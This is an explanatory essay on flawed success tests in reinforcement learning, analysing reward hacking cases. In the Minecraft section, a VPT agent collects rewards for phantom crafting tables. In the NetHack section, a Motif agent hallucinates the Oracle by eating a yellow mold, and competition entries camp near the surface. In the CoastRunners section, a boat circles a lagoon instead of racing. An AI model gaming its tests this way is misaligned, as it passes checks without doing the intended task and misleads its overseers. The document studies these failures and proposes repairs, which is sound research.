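Suppose the intended task is to throw a ball into the bin from a distance. In Davidson and colleagues' language, where `?b` stands for the ball and `?h` for the bin, a test on the final state needs one line:

```lisp
(at-end (in ?h ?b))
```

A history test, adapted from their examples, describes the throw as well:

```lisp
(then
  (once (agent_holds ?b))
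  (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))
  (once (and (in ?h ?b) (not (in_motion ?b)))))
```

The agent must hold the ball, the ball must then move without the agent holding it, and it must come to rest in the bin. The table compares the two tests on six constructed histories.

| What happens | State test | History test | Intended task done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent throws the ball across the room into the bin | true | true | yes |
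| The ball starts in the bin and the agent does nothing | true | false | no |
| The agent knocks the ball off a shelf into the bin without ever holding it | true | false | no |
| The agent walks up to the bin and drops the ball in | true | true | no |
| The agent throws the ball in, lets it settle and takes it out again | false | true | yes |
| The agent throws the ball, which stops on the rim for a moment and then tips in | true | false | yes |

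The history test removes two of the state test's three false passes, because in both cases the agent never held the ball. It also correctly passes the throw after which the agent took the ball out again. But dropping the ball still passes, because the program defines a throw as a release followed by movement. The history test also introduces a missed success. If the ball pauses on the rim before falling into the bin, the throw fails because the pause interrupts the required movement.

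To exclude the drop, the designer can say where the agent must stand. Some participants' games did this. Replacing the first condition with the following one requires the agent to be next to the desk while it holds the ball:

```lisp
(once (and (agent_holds ?b) (adjacent agent desk)))
```

If the desk is across the room from the bin, an agent that carries the ball to the bin now fails, but so does one that makes a good throw from the bed. An agent could still pass by moving the bin next to the desk and dropping the ball in. The language lets the designer prevent this with a setup condition, which must remain true throughout the game and can keep the bin in place. However, the designer has to anticipate each way of cheating to rule it out.

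A history test can do anything a state test can, because it can ignore everything except the last state. But it needs a way to keep track of the past. Davidson and colleagues' interpreter does this by turning each program into a reward machine, a small device that tracks how far the player has got. For the throw, it would check that the agent picks up the ball, then releases it, and then that the ball settles in the bin. It needs to store only the current stage instead of the whole recording.

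Training an agent on such a test is harder because the test can reward the same view of the room at one stage but not at another. The agent needs either a memory or the current stage as an extra input. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write reward machines and tries them on several environments, including XLand-MiniGrid.

### Did the programs capture what the players meant?

Davidson and colleagues checked their translations against the recordings of people playing. The 98 programs had 249 components, such as a setup condition or a type of throw, and participants satisfied 226 of them at least once. The researchers judged 11 of the other 23 to be very hard but possible, and their interpreter could not yet test the remaining 12.

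The researchers also compared each participant's play with that participant's own game. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one component of their program and 56 satisfied every component. Some of the other 42 may have tried and failed, or not tried at all, since they received no extra pay for playing, so their results don't necessarily mean the translations were bad.

This check is better at finding missed successes than false passes. If a program for "throw the ball into the bin" accepted any ball in the bin, the game's creator would satisfy it at least as easily as the correct program, so the translation would look just as good. To find false passes, someone would have to watch the episodes that the programs accepted. Where their interpreter could not fully test a rare condition, Davidson and colleagues did try to make it miss real successes rather than count events that had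 not happened.

### New games from a program

Davidson and colleagues then built a generator for new games. They made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part of its program. They then trained a scoring function to rank the originals above the copies. The function uses 89 features of a program, including whether its parts refer to the same objects and whether people in the recordings ever satisfied its conditions.

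The generator starts from random programs and repeatedly changes them or combines their parts. It sorts the results into 2,000 categories by features such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking they contain, and keeps the highest-scoring game in each. The human games fall into only 47 of these categories. The researchers call a generated game "matched" if its category also contains a human game, and "unmatched" otherwise.

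A hundred new participants rated human, matched and unmatched games on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. The table gives some of the average ratings.

| | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The researchers found no significant difference between human-made and matched games on any of their seven questions. Raters found unmatched games significantly harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like, even though the researchers had used their own function to exclude the ten lowest-scoring ones. Some unmatched games combined parts that made sense separately but did not belong together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, so the study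 could have missed small differences between the groups.

The raters judged English descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, including those of the human games, and never saw the programs themselves. Their answers therefore show whether a game sounds like something a person would invent, but not whether its program accepts the right behaviour. For a generated game, the question of right behaviour arises only when someone expects an agent to follow the description.

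## Minecraft agents rewarded for items they had not crafted

The wool loophole in MineDojo's harvest tests is hypothetical, but researchers at OpenAI caught an agent exploiting a similar inventory count during training. The agent made a crafting table appear in its inventory without crafting one and received the reward for a real table. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent and its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, describes the glitch. Jeff Clune is an author of both papers.

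### Learning to play from video

The VPT agent sees only the screen and plays with a mouse and keyboard, choosing 20 actions per second. This makes even simple tasks hard to learn by trial and error. Chopping one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and Baker and colleagues estimate that a randomly acting agent has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this.

They therefore first trained the agent to imitate people. They paid contractors to play Minecraft and recorded about 2,000 hours of video along with every key press and mouse movement. They used these recordings to train a model to infer a player's actions from video alone, then used it to label 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. They then trained a second network, the foundation model, to predict a player's next action from what the player had seen so far. None of this training used a reward.

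The foundation model learned to chop trees, make planks and occasionally turn the planks into a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and got no further towards better tools.

Baker and colleagues also trained a copy of the foundation model on about 3,000 hours of video showing the first minutes of a new game. This "early-game" model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but it showed no new skills.

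In the last stage of training, the agent learned by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Skilled players usually need more than twenty minutes. Training ran for about 1.4 million episodes. To keep the agent from forgetting what it had learned from people, the researchers penalised it for departing from the behaviour of the model it started from. They weakened this penalty after each of about 4,000 updates, leaving it at roughly 14% of its original strength. The agent could therefore learn any behaviour that earned enough reward, even one that no player in the videos had shown.

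### Fifteen items and their caps

A reward for the diamond pickaxe alone would have been far too sparse, so OpenAI rewarded the agent for each item on the way to it. The reward function in effect contains fifteen success tests, each checking whether the agent has obtained a certain item.

Baker and colleagues worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe to estimate how many of each item a person would gather. The agent earns no reward for copies beyond that number.

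| Item | Cap | Reward each | Total at the cap | What the cap leaves unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | Chopping more than the five logs needed and three spares |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 | Making planks without end |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | Making sticks without end |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 | Making a second table |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | Making a second one |
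| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 | Mining more than a stone pickaxe and a furnace need |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | Making a second one |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 | Making a second one |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 | Mining more than the fuel and torches need |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 | Making torches without end |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 | Mining more than one iron pickaxe needs |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 | Smelting more than one iron pickaxe needs |
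| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 | Making a second one |
| Diamond | none | 8/3 | 8 for three | – |
| Diamond pickaxe | none | 8 | 8 for one | – |

An agent that reaches every cap, finds three diamonds and makes one diamond pickaxe earns 40 points. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no cap because the researchers wanted the agent to continue after its first success. They divided the reward by the quantity because an agent that earned a full point for each of the 20 planks might have concentrated on planks and neglected the crafting table.

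Some of the rewards reflect what people would find useful, even though the agent rarely collected spare logs, placed its torches or burned coal when smelting.

Baker and colleagues knew that the reward could mislead the agent even when it counted items correctly, because the quickest route to one reward can make the next harder to reach. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table again to make the stone pickaxe, so it would do better to pick the table up before digging.

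### How a table appears without being crafted

The glitch is in Minecraft's recipe book, a menu in which a player can click on an item to have its ingredients placed in the crafting grid. Dharna and colleagues describe what happens:

1. The agent opens its inventory and clicks on an item in the recipe book.
2. It closes the inventory before the ingredients appear in the grid.
3. The item shows up in the inventory, although the agent has crafted nothing and used up no ingredients.
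4. The reward function detects the item and pays the agent for obtaining it.

The reward function checked whether the agent had obtained the item, not how, so it rewarded the agent even though the game recorded no crafting event and the agent could not use the item. If the intended task at this stage was to obtain a working crafting table, this was a false pass.

### Why the false pass blocked later progress

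An agent rewarded for a crafting table it never crafted has no table to place, so it can't make a wooden pickaxe. Without that pickaxe it can't mine cobblestone, so it can't make a stone pickaxe or a furnace, or obtain iron. Unless it finds tools in a village chest, it can earn only 4 of the 40 points, for logs, planks, sticks and the table.

The cap may have made this worse. The reward function gives a reward for only one crafting table, so if it counted a table the agent had not crafted towards that limit, crafting a real one would no longer earn anything by itself. The agent's only incentive to craft one would be later rewards it had not yet discovered.

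Baker and colleagues also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 for each action of delay, so those later rewards counted for less. Skilled players take a median of 970 actions to make a crafting table, 1,390 to make wooden tools and 2,790 to make stone tools. At that pace, when the agent is deciding how to get a table, the point for a wooden pickaxe 420 actions after the table is worth 0.999⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.66, and the point for a stone pickaxe 1,820 actions after the table is worth only 0.16.

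Suppose, as a constructed example, that an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts to craft a real table and 60% of its attempts at the glitch. The glitch is then worth 0.6 points per attempt on average, and crafting is worth 0.4 × (1 + L), where L is the discounted value of everything the agent goes on to make with the table. Crafting scores higher only if L is above 0.5. L is close to zero for an agent that has never made a pickaxe, so training favours the glitch. If the agent reliably makes both pickaxes at human speed, L is at least 0.82 and training favours the real table.

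This fits a suggestion by Dharna and colleagues. They think an agent that often reaches the later items will abandon the glitch even if it rediscovers it, because taking the quick reward would mean giving up a much higher total.

### The starting models compared

According to Dharna and colleagues, the glitch appeared in training that started from the foundation model but not in training that started from the early-game model. They do not say how often agents used it. The 2022 paper gives these results:

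| Starting point | Reward reached | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Almost none | Occasional sticks from broken leaves |
| Foundation model | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game model | 25 | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent that started from the early-game model did better than people until the last step, the diamond pickaxe, which people made almost five times as often.

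The glitch may not explain the gap between 13 and 25 points, because the two papers' accounts don't fully agree. Dharna and colleagues write that training from the foundation model failed even at the steps needed for a pickaxe, but the foundation-model run in the 2022 paper collected iron ore, which in Minecraft requires a stone pickaxe. That agent must have had working tools, and it scored 13 points, far more than the 4 available to an agent stuck with a phantom table.

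The later account may describe a different run, or the glitch may have held back the published run for only part of its training. Either way, a missing crafting table can't explain why the published run stopped where it did. Baker and colleagues' explanation, also a conjecture, is that the foundation model was very unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to build on.

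An agent collected rewards for items it had not crafted, and results differed greatly depending on the starting model. Baker and colleagues trained only one agent per condition, so chance may account for part of the difference. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers hypothesized that the glitch was the main reason the foundation model did badly, and that the early-game model escaped it because it was better at basic crafting.

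The second hypothesis is plausible, since the early-game model did craft more. But Dharna and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe this model as trained only on the opening minutes of games. It began as a copy of the foundation model, which had been trained on all the videos, and was then trained further on the opening minutes.

An agent may also get stuck at the crafting table for reasons other than the glitch. When Baker and colleagues trained the early-game model without the penalty for straying from its starting behaviour, it obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They think it forgot how to do the later steps while practising the early ones. To measure the effect of the glitch, someone could train the foundation model again with the same rewards but a test that rejects phantom items.

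### Three ways to repair the test

The simplest repair is to count crafting events instead of items in the inventory. Another is to require the agent to use the item. In simplified code, the three tests are:

```python
def obtained(state, item):
    return state.inventory[item] >= 1

def crafted(start, state, item):
    return state.times_crafted[item] > start.times_crafted[item]

def used(start, state, item):
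    return state.times_used[item] > start.times_used[item]
```

The table shows the tests' results on five invented game histories. It assumes that the game runs each test after every step and counts opening a crafting table as using it.

| What the agent does | Obtained | Crafted | Used | Did it get a working item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafts a table, puts it down and opens it | true | true | true | yes |
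| Makes a phantom table | true | false | false | no |
| Crafts a table just before the episode ends | true | true | false | yes |
| Takes an iron pickaxe from a chest and mines with it | true | false | true | yes |
| Breaks leaves and picks up a stick | true | false | false | yes |

A test that counts crafting events would reject the phantom table. It would have been easy to add, because the researchers' version of Minecraft already reported game statistics as well as the contents of the inventory. An agent also can't easily inflate the count, because crafting uses up ingredients each time. In the eight-log example, by contrast, it could place and break the same log repeatedly.

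The new errors are missed successes. The test rejects the pickaxe from the chest and the stick from the leaves, although both are usable. Agents do get items in these ways. The foundation model took items from village chests, and the untrained network got its few sticks from leaves. These items should count if the intended task is just to have the item, but not if it is to craft it. An agent working toward a diamond pickaxe, for example, can use any working iron pickaxe, whether or not it crafted it.

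Crafting events also cover only nine of the fifteen items. The agent gets logs, cobblestone, coal, iron ore and diamonds by breaking blocks, and iron ingots by smelting, so these six need other tests.

**Requiring use** also rejects the phantom table, since the agent can't use it, and accepts the pickaxe from the chest. MineDojo's tech-tree tasks have such a check. But it delays the reward, so the agent learns nothing from crafting a table until it has also placed and opened it. The check would also fail an agent that finished a diamond pickaxe in the last second of an episode, even though making one was the goal.

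Someone would also have to define "use" for each item. Planks and sticks are ingredients, so using them means crafting something else. The trained agent sometimes burned its wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel once it had moved on to iron tools, which is sensible but may not count as using a pickaxe. A loose definition would allow new false passes, because an agent could satisfy it by hitting dirt once with each new tool.

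**Rewarding only later items** relies on the rules of the game instead of a better check. If the first reward were for cobblestone, an agent could not get it with a crafting table it had not made, because it needs a working pickaxe to mine stone. Similarly, it needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. The diamond pickaxe would still need its own test because no later item depends on it.

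The larger problem is that if cobblestone were the first item rewarded, the agent might go through all of training without receiving any reward. The foundation model makes 0.19 crafting tables per hour, or about one in every 32 ten-minute episodes, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to build on. But neither it nor the early-game model made wooden tools on its own.

A third model would have had a better chance without rewards for the early items. Baker and colleagues trained another copy of the foundation model on recordings of contractors building houses, and it made wooden and stone tools before any reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments it also improved faster at first than the early-game model, which overtook it after about 800,000 episodes. Those experiments rewarded the early items, so they don't show how either model would have done without those rewards.

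## A NetHack agent that hallucinated the character it had to find

In NetHack, an agent had the task of going deep into a dungeon to find a character called the Oracle. It passed the test by staying near the start, eating something that makes the player hallucinate, and waiting beside a monster until the monster looked like the Oracle.

### The journey to the Oracle

NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player guides a hero through a dungeon of more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet from the bottom and escape with it. The game generates new levels each time. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned it into a research platform in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, without changing its rules. They thought winning was out of reach for learning agents, so they defined seven smaller tasks. Meta AI, where most of them worked, described these as "only proxy tasks" for measuring progress.

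One of the seven is to reach the Oracle, who sells hints about the game. According to NetHackWiki's *Oracle (level)*, the Oracle is always on one of levels 5 to 9 in the main branch of the dungeon. The hero starts on level 1, so the agent normally has to find at least four staircases, some behind locked or hidden doors. It must also survive stronger monsters on the way down and stay out of a side branch where the Oracle never appears. The environment awards 1,000 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing for getting closer.

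Küttler and colleagues trained agents on this task for a billion steps each, using four kinds of hero. They also tried adding Random Network Distillation (RND), which gives the agent extra reward for unfamiliar observations. Only one episode succeeded, which they put down to luck. The agents reached an average depth of 1.1 levels, so they hardly ever left the first one. On another task, which rewarded uncovering new parts of the map, agents playing a monk reached an average depth of more than five levels. Agents could therefore learn to go down that far, but the Oracle task gave them no incentive to descend.

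### What the test reads

Küttler and colleagues describe success simply as reaching the Oracle. A more exact account comes from Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*: the environment declares the task complete when a nearby character appears to be the Oracle. Dharna and colleagues likewise describe a check for an Oracle symbol next to the agent that takes no account of hallucination. A simplified reconstruction looks like this:

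```python
def oracle_test(obs):
    x, y = obs.hero_position
    around_hero = obs.glyphs[y-1:y+2, x-1:x+2]
    return (around_hero == ORACLE_GLYPH).any()
```

The condition resembles XLand's `near` relation, but it depends on appearance. A glyph is a number that determines which picture or text character the game draws on a square of the map. The environment gives the agent a grid of 21 × 79 glyphs, with different numbers for different monsters, objects and kinds of floor. Glyphs are more precise than the text characters on the screen, which show both the hero and the Oracle as @.

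But a glyph records what the map shows, and a hallucinating hero sees monsters as other creatures. A newt on the next square may have the glyph of a yeti on one turn and the Oracle's on another. The game still stores the monster's real identity, but a test that reads glyphs doesn't check it. The test relies on the same display as the agent, so the agent can change the test's result by changing what is displayed.

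Along with the map, the environment already gives the agent a list of numbers that includes the hero's current depth. A test that also required a depth of at least five would have rejected any Oracle on the first level.

### How Motif turns game messages into rewards

Motif is a training method that uses a language model's preferences to give an agent intermediate rewards. Klissarov and colleagues applied it to NetHack in three stages.

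The researchers first collected game screens from agents trained to raise the in-game score. Between 10% and 20% of NetHack's screens carry a short message, such as "The door opens." They made 500,000 pairs of screens and had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compare the messages in each pair. They prompted the model to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. It could choose either message or neither.

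Next, they trained a smaller network, the reward model, to assign each message a number r that agrees with these choices. The reward model predicts that Llama 2 will prefer message a to message b with probability

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If "You descend the stairs." has a value of 2 and "It's solid stone." has a value of 0, the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers the stairs message is e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 88%. Training adjusts the values to make the predictions match Llama 2's answers. When Llama 2 chose neither message, training moves the two values closer together.

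Finally, Klissarov and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning on the sum of the message rewards and the task reward. They set the lower half of the message values to zero to reduce noise, and divided each remaining value by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, so repeating one action soon brings little reward.

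For the Oracle task, they used

total reward = 0.1 × message reward + 10 × task reward

and set the task reward for finding the Oracle to 50. By this formula, a success counts for 500, while a message with a value of 1 counts for at most 0.1. The message rewards can teach the agent to survive and explore, but once it discovers how to pass the test, passing matters far more than anything else it could do.

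### What the agent learned to do

The agent trained on both rewards passed the Oracle test in about 30% of episodes, the figure in Klissarov and colleagues' original paper. Dharna and colleagues' 2026 retelling gives 40%. It also places the Oracle on levels 4 to 9, although the game never puts the Oracle shallower than level 5.

Either figure would have been a breakthrough if the passes had been genuine. Agents trained on the task reward alone, with or without RND, had made no progress. Two other exploration methods also failed, as did a version of Motif that gave every message the same value instead of using the language model's choices. But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at what their successful agent was doing, they found that it almost never went past the first level. It had learned this routine:

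1. It survives, often for thousands of steps, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse. The word "Hallu" appears at the bottom of the screen.
3. It looks for another monster and stays near it without attacking, even if the monster attacks first.
4. The monster's appearance keeps changing. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle and the test returns true.

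Every such pass is a false pass.

Holding back from the fight is the strangest part of the routine, since the agent normally attacks monsters. A constructed calculation shows why it pays. Suppose the game gives the monster a new appearance each turn, drawn at random from 400 creatures including the Oracle. The chance that it has looked like the Oracle at least once after n turns is

1 − (399/400)ⁿ

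The chance of having passed is 22% after 100 turns and 50% after 277. An agent that kills the monster on the third turn has had less than a 1% chance of passing and must find another monster before the hallucination wears off. With four monsters around the agent, the chance after 100 turns rises to 63%, but the agent is in more danger. The real odds depend on the details of the game, but each turn the agent survives beside a monster gives it another chance to pass.

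### A test that ignores hallucinated sightings

Klissarov and colleagues then fixed the test with a modified task, `oracle-sober`, in which the agent succeeds only if it stands by the Oracle while not hallucinating. An agent trained on the message rewards and this task's reward still learned to find the Oracle, but its success rate was lower than the original agent's on the original test. The researchers called its performance satisfactory and reported the success rate only in a graph.

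The success rate fell mostly because the repair removed false passes, so the drop is not evidence of a worse agent. The original 30% consisted largely of these passes, which makes it a poor measure of how often that agent could find the real Oracle. With the trick excluded, the agent had to make the whole journey, which is harder than waiting for a mold on the first level.

The modified test still relies on appearances and disregards them only while the hero is hallucinating. A test could instead check the game's record of which creature stands on each square. Another option is to change the task. *MaestroMotif* (2024), a later NetHack project, leaves out the Oracle task and asks agents to reach the Oracle's level, called Delphi. It does this because a player has to pass through Delphi to win the game but need not interact with the Oracle, not because of the hallucination problem.

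The table compares the four tests on constructed histories. In the third, the Oracle looks like a yeti throughout.

| What the agent does | Original | Sober | Creature's identity | Delphi reached | Found the Oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks down to Delphi and stands beside the Oracle | true | true | true | true | yes |
| Hallucinates on level 1 until a newt looks like the Oracle | true | false | false | false | no |
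| Stands beside the real Oracle while hallucinating | false | false | true | true | yes |
| Reaches Delphi but stays far from the Oracle | false | false | false | true | no |

The original test can pass an agent that hasn't found the Oracle and fail one that has, because hallucination can make another monster look like the Oracle or the Oracle look like another monster. The sober test prevents the false pass but still fails an agent that reaches the Oracle while hallucinating. This matters little in practice, because the agent can wait beside the Oracle until the hallucination ends.

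Only the identity test gets every row right. However, it needs information about the creatures that the environment's standard observations don't include, so someone would have to extract it from the game. The Delphi test is easier to write because it only has to recognise the level. Its false pass in the last row matters if the agent is meant to reach the Oracle, but not if the goal is to measure progress through the game.

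### The same test with a reworded prompt

In a separate experiment, Klissarov and colleagues kept the original test and rewrote the prompt for Llama 2. They requested much the same judgement, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal.

With this prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon to find the Oracle, as intended. The test would still have accepted a hallucinated Oracle, but the agent did not learn to produce one. The two prompts led to similar results on the task of raising the game's score.

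Klissarov and colleagues attribute the difference to the new wording, which changed some of the language model's preferences, and so changed the message rewards and what the agent practised. They do not identify the messages responsible. The agent may tend to settle on the first way it finds to pass the test, so a slight change in the rewards early in training could determine whether it learns to use the mold or the stairs.

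This makes the test's fault easy to overlook. If Klissarov and colleagues had used only the reworded prompt, they would have seen an agent finding the Oracle as intended and might have concluded that the test was sound. Watching an agent do the intended task reveals little about what else the test accepts, so the test's author also has to consider which other behaviour could make it return true.

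### Misalignment by composition, or a better explorer?

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges from combining "rewards that otherwise lead to aligned behaviors when optimized individually". They support this by comparing three agents. The agent trained only on the task reward did not find the trick, and the agent trained only on message rewards played much as a person would, fighting monsters, gaining experience and staying alive for longer. Only the agent trained on both learned to hallucinate the Oracle.

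A simpler explanation is that the test accepted hallucinated Oracles from the beginning, but agents trained on the task reward alone were too weak to get that far. The message rewards produced an agent that could survive, kill a mold and eat it, so it found the loophole. This fits what Krakovna and colleagues expect, that stronger learners will find loopholes that weaker ones miss.

The weak point in the composition argument is its claim that the task reward is aligned. An agent trained on that reward alone did not hallucinate the Oracle, but it did not find the real one either. It almost never received the reward, so its behaviour is little evidence of what the reward encourages.

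The sober test also counts against a strong reading of "composition", in which combining the two kinds of reward is enough to cause the problem. It kept both kinds and changed only the success condition, to exclude hallucinations, and the agent then learned the intended task. The original test was therefore a necessary part of the problem, whatever the message rewards contributed.

Exploration skill alone does not explain the results either. The agent with the reworded prompt reached the Oracle's level, which takes far more exploration than the trick does, yet it did not adopt the trick. Unless the difference was due to chance in training, the content of the message rewards must have influenced which route the agent learned.

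Klissarov and colleagues' list of the most highly rewarded messages suggests how the agent found the trick. It includes several messages announcing that the hero has killed a monster and two asking whether to eat a corpse. With the default prompt, the agent therefore earned small rewards for the first steps of the trick before it had ever seen a false Oracle. The other exploration methods rewarded novelty, but not these steps in particular, which may be why they never led to the trick.

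Hallucination may even have increased the message rewards directly. In NetHack, it changes monsters' names in messages as well as their appearance on the map. One of the highly rewarded messages is about a monster biting the hero. If the hero is hallucinating, a newt's repeated bites can produce messages about a yeti, a dragon and a gnome lord. Each counts as a new message, so dividing by N³ hardly reduces its reward, and an agent could earn extra reward by standing still and being bitten. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, agents trained on message rewards alone should also eat yellow molds unusually often.

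Results with different language models do not settle the question. The agent passed the Oracle test much more consistently with preferences from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with those from the 13- or 7-billion-parameter versions. Better rewards may have made the agent explore better and so find the loophole, or the largest model's preferences may have happened to favour the steps of the trick.

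On balance, the evidence suggests that the test was flawed and that the message rewards helped the agent exploit it. It does not show that two sound rewards became unsound when combined. The term still describes a practical danger, because a researcher who trained a separate agent on each reward and watched both would have found nothing wrong.

A further experiment could separate the explanations by taking an agent that had already learned the trick, removing the message rewards and continuing to train it on the original task reward. If the agent kept eating molds and waiting for the Oracle to appear, the task reward would be enough to sustain the behaviour, and the message rewards would have mattered only for discovering it. If the agent gave up the trick although it could still perform it, the combination of task and message rewards would have been doing more than helping it explore.

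## Points for partial progress that an agent can collect repeatedly

Many games and training rewards give the same number of points each time an agent repeats a step, so the agent can score more by repeating one early step than by completing the task. Motif, the method behind the hallucinating NetHack agent, instead reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared.

### Why designers pay for steps along the way

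Suppose a task has five stages, and an untrained agent gets through each with a probability of 1 in 10. If only passing the success test earns a reward, the agent receives one in 1 of 100,000 episodes. If completing the first stage also earns a reward, the agent receives one in 1 of 10 episodes and can get better at that stage before it ever completes the second. This fits the MineDojo results, where agents learned to hunt and milk cows only with a shaped reward.

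However, the extra reward changes what the agent learns to do. If R is the reward from the success test and F is the shaped reward, training maximises the total R + F, and the behaviour with the highest total may have a low R. This happens easily when F is given for something the agent can undo and do again, or that the game restores by itself.

### The boat that never finished its race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

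The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

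A 20% advantage is modest, but training favours a loop that scores even slightly more than racing does. Human players see the same points on the screen and race anyway, because they know the points are secondary.

The points in CoastRunners are the game's own score, but Krakovna and colleagues later described them as a shaping reward that the agent was given, which suggests that the researchers added them. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents. The source of the points affects how the problem can be fixed, because a designer can simply remove a bonus they wrote but needs another measure of progress to replace a commercial game's score.

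Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or if the track had lacked a lagoon. Giving points for targets is reasonable on a track where a boat passes each target once. Someone would have had to study the map and the timing of the targets, as well as the scoring rule, to find the fault in advance.

OpenAI's post suggested several remedies but reported no trial of them on CoastRunners. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also judge some of the agent's episodes, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing.

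### When circling pays more than finishing

A hypothetical boat race shows why a bigger reward for finishing is a poor fix. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the boat finishes. The finish is 200 steps away and gives 100 points once. A loop beside the starting point takes 20 steps and gives 30 points each time, so the boat can complete 50 loops and collect 1,500 points.

| What the boat does | Total if finishing pays 100 | Total if finishing pays 400 | Finishes? |
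|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the finish | 100 | 400 | yes |
| Circles for all 1,000 steps | 1,500 | 1,500 | no |
| Circles for 800 steps, then finishes | 1,300 | 1,600 | yes |

The boat earns 1.5 points per step by circling, so it forgoes 300 points during the trip to the finish. If the prize for finishing is above 300 points, the boat scores highest by circling for as long as it can and then finishing. The direct route is never best, whatever the prize, because circling for the first 800 steps adds 1,200 points.

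Discounting changes this. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step and the episode has no time limit, circling forever is worth about 135 points. A prize 200 steps away is worth only 13% of its undiscounted value, so it must exceed about 1,000 points for the direct route to be best.

The designer could instead award points for each target only once, much as OpenAI's Minecraft reward stopped rewarding logs after the eighth. If the three targets are worth 10 points each, the boat can earn at most 30 from them. It will make one detour through the lagoon and then finish, for a total of 130. This requires the game to record which targets the boat has already hit.

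In all these versions, the success test still correctly measures whether the boat has finished. A researcher who plotted only the total reward would see the circling boat improve steadily, even though the test returned false in every episode.

### Staying near the surface in NetHack

The NetHack Challenge, a competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, received 631 submissions. Entrants could train an agent or write a program by hand. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers ranked entries by games won, then median score, then mean score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

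NetHack's score rises when the hero kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon, and new monsters keep appearing. For human players, the score is a fair sign of good play. In a sample of 20,000 winning games, the average score was 6.98 million. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately keep their score low while trying to win.

Hambro and colleagues found that some entries intentionally stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, and that two of the neural entries seemed to stay on the first level. This protected weak heroes from dangerous monsters. It probably also explains why so many heroes starved, since a hero who does not explore soon runs out of food. Some entries ended their games once they passed a certain score, to save evaluation time.

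The rules encouraged this caution. The organisers rotated the hero's role, so an entry had to play weak tourists and healers as well as strong Valkyries. A few exceptional games barely raise a median score, so teams gained most by making their weaker heroes safer.

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on early levels and kill monsters there. But people wrote the top three programs by hand and chose the strategy themselves, knowing how the competition would rank entries, so "learned" is misleading for those three.

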